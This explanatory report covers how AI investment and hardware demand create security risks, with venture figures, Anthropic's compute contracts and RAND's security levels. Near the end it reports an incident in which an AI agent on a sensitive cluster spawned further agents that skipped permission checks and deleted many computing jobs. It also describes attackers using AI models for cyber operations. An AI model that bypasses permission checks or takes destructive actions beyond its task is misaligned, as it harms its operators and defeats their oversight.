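# How investment in AI companies and their demand for computing hardware create security risks

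## What AI companies hold that others want

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) raise money from investors and spend much of it on computing hardware, which they use to build and run models. Models are programs that write text and software, analyse documents or carry out tasks on a computer. A small number of companies make the most capable ones. Much of what these companies produce with the money is digital, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice for a long time. People who study the industry disagree on whether this investment makes theft and attack more likely, and on which losses would matter most.

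### Training, inference and compute

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called the *model weights*, and a comparatively short program that applies them to whatever the user types. The developer sets the weights through *training*. The model processes enormous amounts of text and predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Large clusters of chips repeat this for weeks or months. In later, cheaper rounds, people or other programs grade the model's answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make answers with good grades more likely. Anyone with the file of weights can then run the model without the developer.

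*Inference* is running a finished model to answer requests. A single machine cannot serve millions of users, so the company loads copies of the weights onto many machines and keeps them online around the clock.

Training and inference both consume *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power needed to run them, but training a frontier model costs far more than using one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND, collected public estimates of both costs. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years at a reported cost of $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the training cost and pays only for inference. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies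 how the weights fit together, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights themselves. These estimates are for models from 2023. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing roughly fivefold a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some frontier developers own data centres. They also rent capacity from large general cloud companies or from *specialised AI clouds* (also called neoclouds). Neoclouds are often young, venture-funded companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

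### Five kinds of asset

**Model weights** are stored in one or more very large files. RAND estimated that GPT-4's take up terabytes, and this size helps the defender. Copying two terabytes out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the company caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, it takes more than eighteen days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought they were an extremely useful barrier that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm that work.

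Few people need to read the whole weights file, though experts disagreed on how few. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure until the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens. Securing the machines that hold the weights is harder than limiting the number of people. RAND lists five settings where a company has to protect them: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation on its own premises. A poorly guarded copy in any one of these settings leaves the weights open to theft, however well the other copies are protected.

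AI companies hold the weights of some models that they do not offer to the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it has no current plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders cannot rent such a model, so to use it they would have to steal it or find an employee willing to help.

**Algorithmic insights** are the methods and know-how for building a better model with the same compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data, improve the main training run. Others improve the finished base model with little extra compute, and still others speed up inference or get better answers from the same weights. An insight may take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, or a few sentences.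 It can be found in source code, design documents, chat channels and board slides, and everyone who worked on it knows it. Researchers need access to it, and the engineers who implement it often do too.

An insight's value does not indicate how easily a company can guard it. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, is a compact enough idea that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

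Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately. A stolen research insight doesn't provide one, but the thief can apply it to every model he builds afterwards if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve each generation of models he trained from then on.

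**Training data** can be larger than the weights, and GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Much of it is hardly secret, since developers copy it from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators who can resell it. The part worth stealing is what the company has made itself, by selecting and cleaning data and by paying people to write feedback. Many people handle that feedback. According to Anthropic's own account, summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors held about 133 million exchanges with its models from May 2025 to April 2026 to produce human feedback. Only the vendors had vetted these workers.

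**Customers' conversations and files** include whatever people type or upload: contracts, source code, private worries. Text takes up little space. If an exchange averages five kilobytes (an assumption, for scale), 133 million exchanges total about 665 gigabytes, less than the weights of a single large model. The amount stored at any moment depends on how long the company keeps it. Anthropic is moving toward 30-day retention for its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is, partly because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Longer retention helps the company catch attackers but also leaves more data for an attacker to find. These records pass through the inference machines and logging systems, and some staff can read them. Customers also hold their own passwords or access keys, and the AI company has little control over how well they protect them.

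**Access to the hardware** is the only one of the five assets that nobody can copy. An intruder who controls a cluster can run his own work without paying, sabotage the owner's work, or reach model weights held in the machines' memory. Access can take the form of a login, a key or physical presence in the building, and a larger cluster gives the intruder more computing power. Those with some access include the cloud provider's staff, the technicians who replace parts, and suppliers whose code or equipment ends up in the cluster. RAND's guidance on stopping serious criminals covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

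### Who wants them

Criminals want money. They can use stolen customer files to extort a victim, and stolen computing time is easy for them to use. One of RAND's examples is SamSam, a program that locked victims' computers until they paid. Its makers had taken $5.9 million by 2018. Model weights are probably harder for an ordinary gang to profit from, because it would need either a buyer or chips to run them on.

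Rival firms want to build better models sooner. They already have chips and engineers, so an insight into how to do this is worth more to them than to almost anyone else. They can also gain some of another model's abilities without a break-in by training their own model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*.

An *insider* is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the company properly granted. Some insiders act out of grievance or greed. Others act for an outside party, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists methods such parties use, including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job at the target company. Experts at the study's workshop consistently ranked such human routes as the most serious threat to algorithmic insights. They included employees who say too much at a conference, although these employees are not strictly insiders and no technical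 control will stop them.

States may want all five assets, for military and economic advantage or for intelligence on the people who use the service. A state short of advanced chips has a particular reason to want insights, because better methods make up for some of the missing hardware. States also have the most ways to obtain these assets. They can intercept communications, give their agents legal cover, and stockpile *zero-days*, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so no fix exists when the flaws are first exploited.

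Ordinary estimates of what an attack costs are misleading when the attacker is a state. Such an estimate might include, say, $500,000 for a flaw in a popular web browser. As RAND observes, a state that has already found the flaw, and built the teams and tools to exploit it, pays far less than that to attack one more target. Each use still carries a risk, since the victim may discover the flaw and close it.

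### RAND's five security levels

To compare defences, RAND sorted attackers by the skill, time and money behind a single operation and defined a *security level* (SL) to match each class. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones. RAND is more cautious about the highest level, SL5, saying only that someone could "plausibly" claim such a system thwarts most of the operations it faces.

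| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with sensitive access and far smaller means |
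| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

SL1 is ordinary good practice: two-factor authentication, access logs, and the use of established cloud providers. It stops little beyond trivial attacks.

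At SL2, a company applies the industry's best practice everywhere. It keeps model weights on servers and off staff laptops, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 is not expected to protect against insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Under SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has unauthorised access. It therefore keeps the weights in restricted central storage and lets staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also sets up two independent layers of security, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in the same class because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

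At SL4, the critical checks move from software to hardware, including the limit on how fast data can leave. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while using them. Attackers at this level may have many zero-days, so RAND calls for four independent layers of defense. It also calls for the company to vet its investors.

SL5 doubles the number of layers to eight. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where they are used to answer live requests, and rules would prevent even authorised staff from carrying much data out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

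The scale is based on expert judgement, drawn from 32 interviews and a search for real attacks of each type, rather than on measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-days from the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The scale covers only weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel one for insights, using the same five classes of attacker. A company might reasonably be at level four for its weights and level two for its insights.

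### The claim in four links

The claim that investment in AI creates security risks is a chain:

1. Investment buys hardware and models.
2. Hardware and models concentrate value in a few organisations.
3. That value, together with new points of access, draws more attempts at theft and attack.
4. The attempts cause losses.

The conclusion is weaker if any step in the argument doesn't hold. For instance, attackers drawn to valuable targets may fail, and those who get in may take nothing useful. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It reports that a small number of private developers increasingly attract attackers and face state threats that no company can handle alone. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

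Anthropic's risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, gives more specific reasons to expect weight theft to become harder to prevent. New compute comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity, and models improve faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as companies close the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. These are a developer's expectations about its own exposure, and they give little evidence of how many attempts succeed.

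When losses occur, the company does not bear all of them. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the harm to the hospitals is an *external cost*, the part of a loss that falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it.

People disagree about whether the growing value of what AI companies hold leads to more attempted thefts, and whether those attempts lead to more losses. Some think growth outruns protection. They emphasize that greater value attracts more attempts, and argue that targets and points of access multiply faster than companies can secure them. Others think growth pays for protection. They doubt that more attempts lead to more losses, because the money that makes a company worth robbing also buys its defences. A third group thinks capability leaks mainly through outputs, people and openly published models. They doubt that value stays concentrated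 in a few guarded files, since a competitor can acquire much of it without stealing any weights.

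## How investment turned into demand for hardware

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have raised much of their money as *venture capital*, which is money invested in private companies in return for shares. Between January and September 2026, investors worldwide put $698.3 billion into venture capital deals, more than in any of the previous four full years. AI companies received $495.5 billion of it, or 71%. Both sums are from the data company CB Insights, as reported in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

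### How much money, and for whom

Other organisations report different totals. Crunchbase, another data company, counted $679 billion for the same nine months, according to National Law Review (2026). The accounting firm KPMG counted $728.3 billion, according to newmoney's *KPMG* (2026).

| Who counted | January to September 2026 | Third quarter alone | Largest deal in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
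| CB Insights | $698.3 billion | $187.2 billion | OpenAI, $10 billion |
| Crunchbase | $679 billion | $159 billion | Two companies, $5 billion each |
| KPMG | $728.3 billion | $170.9 billion | Databricks, $5 billion |

Each organisation searches for deals itself and applies its own rules about which to count. CB Insights includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club, although its measure is meant to cover start-ups. It also assigns a $10 billion investment in OpenAI to the third quarter, while the other two either left it out or assigned it to another period. Totals also change after publication. Crunchbase first put the third quarter of 2025 at $97 billion, the figure in BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025), and has since raised it to $104 billion. Still, the highest total for 2026 is only about 7% above the lowest, and CB Insights' total is twice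 what it was a year earlier.

According to CB Insights, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of all venture investment worldwide and 46% of venture investment in AI. Nearly all of it came from three rounds: $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic early in the year, and $65 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter. In February, OpenAI, Anthropic and the self-driving car company Waymo received 83% of all venture funding, according to Crunchbase data reported in *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026).

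The increase began before 2026. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026) put global venture investment at $391.9 billion in 2024 and more than $500 billion in 2025. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $469 billion, up 47% from the year before. AI companies alone raised more than that $469 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that AI's share of venture investment was about 27% in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The share rose to 53% in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku. Polski rynek VC schłodzony* (2026). Estimates vary by source, and Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026) puts the share at 61% for the first quarter of 2026.

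The evidence that venture capital is concentrated in a few companies is much stronger than the evidence that fewer companies are getting money. According to Crunchbase, 27 companies received about a third of all venture capital in the third quarter. CB Insights counted almost 23,500 deals in the nine months, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier, but small deals are often reported late, so recent counts tend to be too low. KPMG (2026) reported a drop from 10,277 deals in the first quarter to 8,467 in the second, the fewest since 2017. But its initial count for the first quarter was 8,464, according to Business Standard's *Global VC hits all time high* (2026), almost the same as the initial count for the second. KPMG's initial counts have stayed between about 8,000 and 8,500 in every quarter since late 2025. In the United States, the number of deals from seed (a company's first sizeable round) to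 Series E (a much later one) has grown each year since 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026).

Funding fell in the third quarter, by 14.8% according to CB Insights and by about 25% according to KPMG (2026). This was mostly because the second quarter had included Anthropic's $65 billion round. Without that round, KPMG's second-quarter figure would be $162.4 billion, a little below the third quarter's $170.9 billion. According to CB Insights, AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic raised $93 billion in the third quarter, up from roughly $88 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic raised less over the summer, but these figures show little sign that investors were pulling out of AI.

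### What a developer buys

The best evidence of how AI companies spend investors' money is the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026. An S-1 is the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and has not yet had to disclose its finances in the same way.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its running costs of about $17 billion (revenue of $16.29 billion plus an operating loss of $693 million). Its compute and infrastructure spending was up from $2.33 billion a year earlier and exceeded the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Marketing and fees to the partners who resell its models took around $3 billion, leaving roughly $5 billion for staff, data and everything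 else, including the outside vendors whose workers write feedback on the models.

Anthropic has a small staff for a company of its value. It reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Dividing its total revenue for the period by that figure gives an average of about 5,300 employees.

Anthropic's contracts for future compute are far larger than its current compute bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the contracts disclosed in the filing. Most are for either GPUs, chips made mainly by Nvidia, or TPUs, chips Google designed for AI.

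| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
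| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

These add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion, but the sum mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. Other published totals differ. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Mint later reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, citing the prospectus. About half of that is due through 2030, and deals without a fixed price add another $150 billion to $175 billion. Some of the increase reflects new deals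 that Anthropic signed. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It then added about $245 billion in new minimums, including leases.

Developers sign contracts so far ahead because data centres take time to build. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. When it runs short, it rents extra compute at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit. A developer that orders too little loses customers or overpays, and one that orders too much pays for chips it may not need. For now, Anthropic is more worried about ordering too little.

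Investment becomes demand for hardware before most of the money is spent. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank can promise to pay for a data centre over many years, and the supplier can start building based on that promise. KPMG noted in its third-quarter review that investors themselves were moving toward compute capacity, semiconductors, data centres and power generation, partly out of concern that shortages would limit growth.

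### The specialised AI clouds

Three of the largest venture deals in the third quarter went to specialised AI clouds. Crusoe raised $3.9 billion, Nscale $2.4 billion and Fluidstack $1.5 billion, according to CB Insights. KPMG (2026) reports that Nscale had already raised $2 billion in the first quarter. UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026) reports that Firmus Technologies, an Australian builder of AI data centres, raised $2 billion in the third quarter.

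These are large sums for young companies, though Crusoe, Nscale and Fluidstack together received only about 4% of the quarter's venture funding. Their contracts with customers matter more than this funding. Nscale raised about $4.4 billion from investors in its two rounds of 2026, while its agreement with Anthropic alone is worth up to $44.6 billion. A young company can show such an agreement to lenders and chip suppliers as evidence that someone will pay for the hardware once it is running. A neocloud can therefore grow quickly on relatively little venture capital if its customers have raised a lot.

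Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Lambda's $41.3 billion contract if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a facility in time. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its targets. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are bigger and more established, have firmer terms. They can hold Anthropic to its minimum payments unless they seriously breach the contract, although Anthropic can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Neoclouds such as Lambda and Nscale thus carry more of the risk of delay, which gives them a strong reason to build fast.

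Frontier AI developers are evidently short enough of hardware to rent it from competitors. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceXAI, which was formed when the rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, a developer of frontier models. SpaceXAI expects to be providing Anthropic with about $3.1 billion of compute a month by the end of 2026. After the arrangement's initial periods end in early 2027, either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice.

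### Training gathers hardware and inference spreads it

During training, thousands of chips work together on one model. After each small step, they have to combine their results before any can start the next, so a slow connection delays the whole cluster. Developers therefore place training chips close together on very fast networks, in as few buildings as the power supply allows. They can split a run between sites, but this slows training or requires expensive links.

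Inference can be spread across many data centres, because a small group of machines with a full copy of the weights can answer each person's question independently. A company can rent these groups of machines from several suppliers. Spreading them out puts the service closer to its users and reduces the damage if one site fails, but it also creates more copies of the weights.

The distinction between training and inference has become less clear as training methods have changed. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a very large number of answers, which graders then score. Producing the answers is inference, although no customer is involved and the developer counts it as part of training.

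Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, took up to another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

That last category includes a lot of inference, so 66% is not the share for training. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and all of that work runs on copies of the weights inside the company. The percentages are also shares of spending, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing depending on the supplier and the chip. Anthropic was short of compute throughout, so the customers' share partly reflects how the company rationed it.

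Anthropic's spending on serving customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion in a year, but its share of the total fell because spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Both the concentrated and dispersed parts of the hardware are growing, the concentrated part probably faster. Other developers may divide their compute differently, especially those with many free users.

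### How much of this is venture capital

The funding totals overstate the role of venture firms. A venture fund collects money from pension funds, universities and other large investors and buys shares in young companies. In the first nine months of 2026, these funds raised $157.9 billion worldwide, according to UDN, while companies received $728.3 billion, according to KPMG. Funds can also invest money they raised earlier, but they raised only $145.9 billion in all of 2025. Most of what CB Insights and the others call venture investment must have come from other sources.

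Much of the money comes from hedge funds, governments' investment funds and large corporations. In the United States, these investors took part in about 30% of venture deals in 2025, and those deals made up 83% of the money invested, according to NVCA (2026), the American venture industry's association. The investors themselves supplied less than 83%, because the figure includes the full value of every deal they joined. If a chip maker puts $1 billion into a $30 billion round, for example, all $30 billion is counted. NVCA conservatively estimates that these investors contributed $80 billion to $100 billion or more, out of a total of $320 billion. KPMG's figure for corporate investors also counts whole deals. Corporations took part in deals worth $149.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of the global total, but their own contribution was smaller by an unknown amount.

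Revenue from customers has also become a major source of money. In 2025, Anthropic took in $4.59 billion and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so investors were paying for much of its compute. By the first half of 2026, its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that period, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose mainly because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, which raised the value of notes that some investors could exchange for shares.

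Anthropic has spent very little of what investors gave it. Of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, notes this and puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion. Venture capital paid for the early models, but has since served mainly as a reserve behind Anthropic's commitments to suppliers. Those commitments will be harder to meet than its current bills. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest contracts alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue, so losing one or two would hurt.

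OpenAI seems to depend more heavily on investors than Anthropic, since its losses grew in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit. OpenAI's revenue figures are less reliable because they come from an unnamed source, who told Reuters in October 2026 that the company had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

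AI companies are now also raising money on the stock market. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The sale raised almost as much as Anthropic had raised from venture investors in the first nine months of the year. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Venture investors had valued it at $380 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion in first-quarter funding rounds, according to Business Today's *AI startups now make up nearly half of US venture capital market* (2026). OpenAI is reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

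Some of the hardware is financed through arrangements that work much like loans. Under its lease from Broadcom, Anthropic gets the use of chips over five years and pays $161.2 billion in rent, plus interest. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can also build data centres with profits from their other businesses and rent the capacity to Anthropic, whose minimum commitments to the three total nearly $270 billion. The three companies' construction spending does not appear in the venture totals.

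The sources are hard to separate because some companies have several roles. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and many of those companies want to use its chips. RAND's fourth security level includes vetting a company's investors, and some of Anthropic's investors also run the machines that store its model weights.

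Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on renting that company's chips. The money counts once as venture investment and again as the cloud company's revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Some investors worry about this "circular financing", which makes demand look stronger than it would be if only the developer's customers were paying. Investment totals do not separate it from other funding. The chips are still real, and someone has to build and guard the data centre whether or not the investment turns out well.

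Venture capital was decisive at the start and still pays for much of what loss-making developers do, but it is only one of several sources of funding for the current expansion. A fall in venture funding would take a while to reduce hardware purchases. According to Reuters' report on the earlier prospectus, about 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic had then promised was either impossible to cancel or owed whether or not it used the compute. The contracts with SpaceXAI and the neoclouds are easier to leave, so a downturn would probably affect those newer suppliers first.

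## The view that growth outruns protection

When a developer signs a contract with a new supplier, it takes on another set of machines and people to secure. Those who hold that growth outruns protection think this work keeps falling further behind, and some of their best evidence comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic made a version of the argument in an appendix on model weight security, part of a risk report published on 14 August 2026.

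### Why Anthropic expects protection to get harder

According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's first reason is that new compute keeps coming from providers whose security varies in maturity. A thief can target the provider with the weakest protection for its copy of the model weights, so strong security at Google or Amazon does not make up for weak security elsewhere.

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of self-imposed safety rules, Anthropic committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams. The author reads this as including teams at the hosting companies, while admitting some ambiguity, and doubts that Anthropic could stop them. A host controls the building and the hardware, and the machines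 ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that a May 2025 policy change had addressed the concern. After the change, the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and the post's author inferred that Anthropic counts executives at the companies that host its weights among them. If so, Anthropic may be keeping its commitment, but the new wording does not protect the weights from those companies. One of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceXAI, is also a competitor.

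A growing company can overlook some of its suppliers. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Workers at outside vendors use these platforms to write feedback on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic also expects attackers to benefit from better models faster than defences mature. An attacker can use a new model as soon as they have access to it, but a defender who learns of a flaw has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine without interrupting service.

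Some evidence suggests that attackers are already benefiting. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of people who had used AI for cyber operations over about a year. Anthropic rated 33% of them medium risk or higher in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. Much of the growth was in the most harmful activities, such as moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network or copying stored passwords. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

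These findings support the argument less than they may seem to. Anthropic rated the attackers itself, and a larger share of high-risk attackers does not necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded. Anthropic also says it disrupted the activity in every case it described in September.

A developer can withhold its strongest models from attackers, but this helps only until someone else releases similar models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI began releasing some of its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that within months other companies had released open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, and OpenAI described their cyber capabilities as only a few months behind the frontier.

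Anthropic also argues that its efforts to prevent misuse make theft relatively more attractive. It checks customers more strictly and shortens some of the reasoning its models show, which makes that text less useful for distillation.

Suppose distilling a model would cost an attacker $20 million and stealing it would cost $50 million. If new obstacles raise the cost of distillation to $80 million, theft becomes the cheaper option, although it is no easier than before. Some attackers will give up. Others, probably including states, will value the model at more than $50 million and try to steal it. A company that restricts distillation therefore has more reason to strengthen the security of its weights.

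### The attackers Anthropic does not plan for

Anthropic's current protections follow its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of new zero-days. In such a chain, an attacker exploits several unknown flaws in turn, perhaps one to enter an employee's laptop and another to get from there to a server. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect its model weights against such insiders and states.

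Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the attackers it covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees acting for a government, willingly or under pressure. According to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called this a minor revision. In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

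Anthropic's most capable models have the same protection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objected that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions and that the theft of Model 2, the internal model it does not plan to release, would be extremely bad. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, so a thief might gain a tool for building further models. Axios reported that Anthropic is less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

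Another incident in the risk report shows how hard it can be for a company to track work on its own systems. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion.

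Anthropic believes this was an accident, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters, as ai.rud.is points out. An insider who directed such agents more carefully might have gone unnoticed.

### The December 2026 ratings

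On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. If that is right, the companies can probably keep out criminal groups but not a skilled team working for a government. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by *Daily Sabah* that it could not independently verify the report.

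Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments. It said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. The objection is reasonable, because assessors who cannot inspect a company's systems may miss defences that it keeps secret. They may also miss weaknesses, so the company's true level of security could be higher or lower than its rating.

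The rating for Anthropic is consistent with the company's own statements. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with sensitive access, but ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. A company that did no more than meet ASL-3 would probably rate at or slightly below SL3, although the two scales do not match exactly.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council at the White House, has examined how both companies protect their systems. She told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3, a level she considers well below what is needed to resist a state like China. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Rosen thinks stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She accepts that these steps could slow model development.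 She also argues that the companies need more help from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

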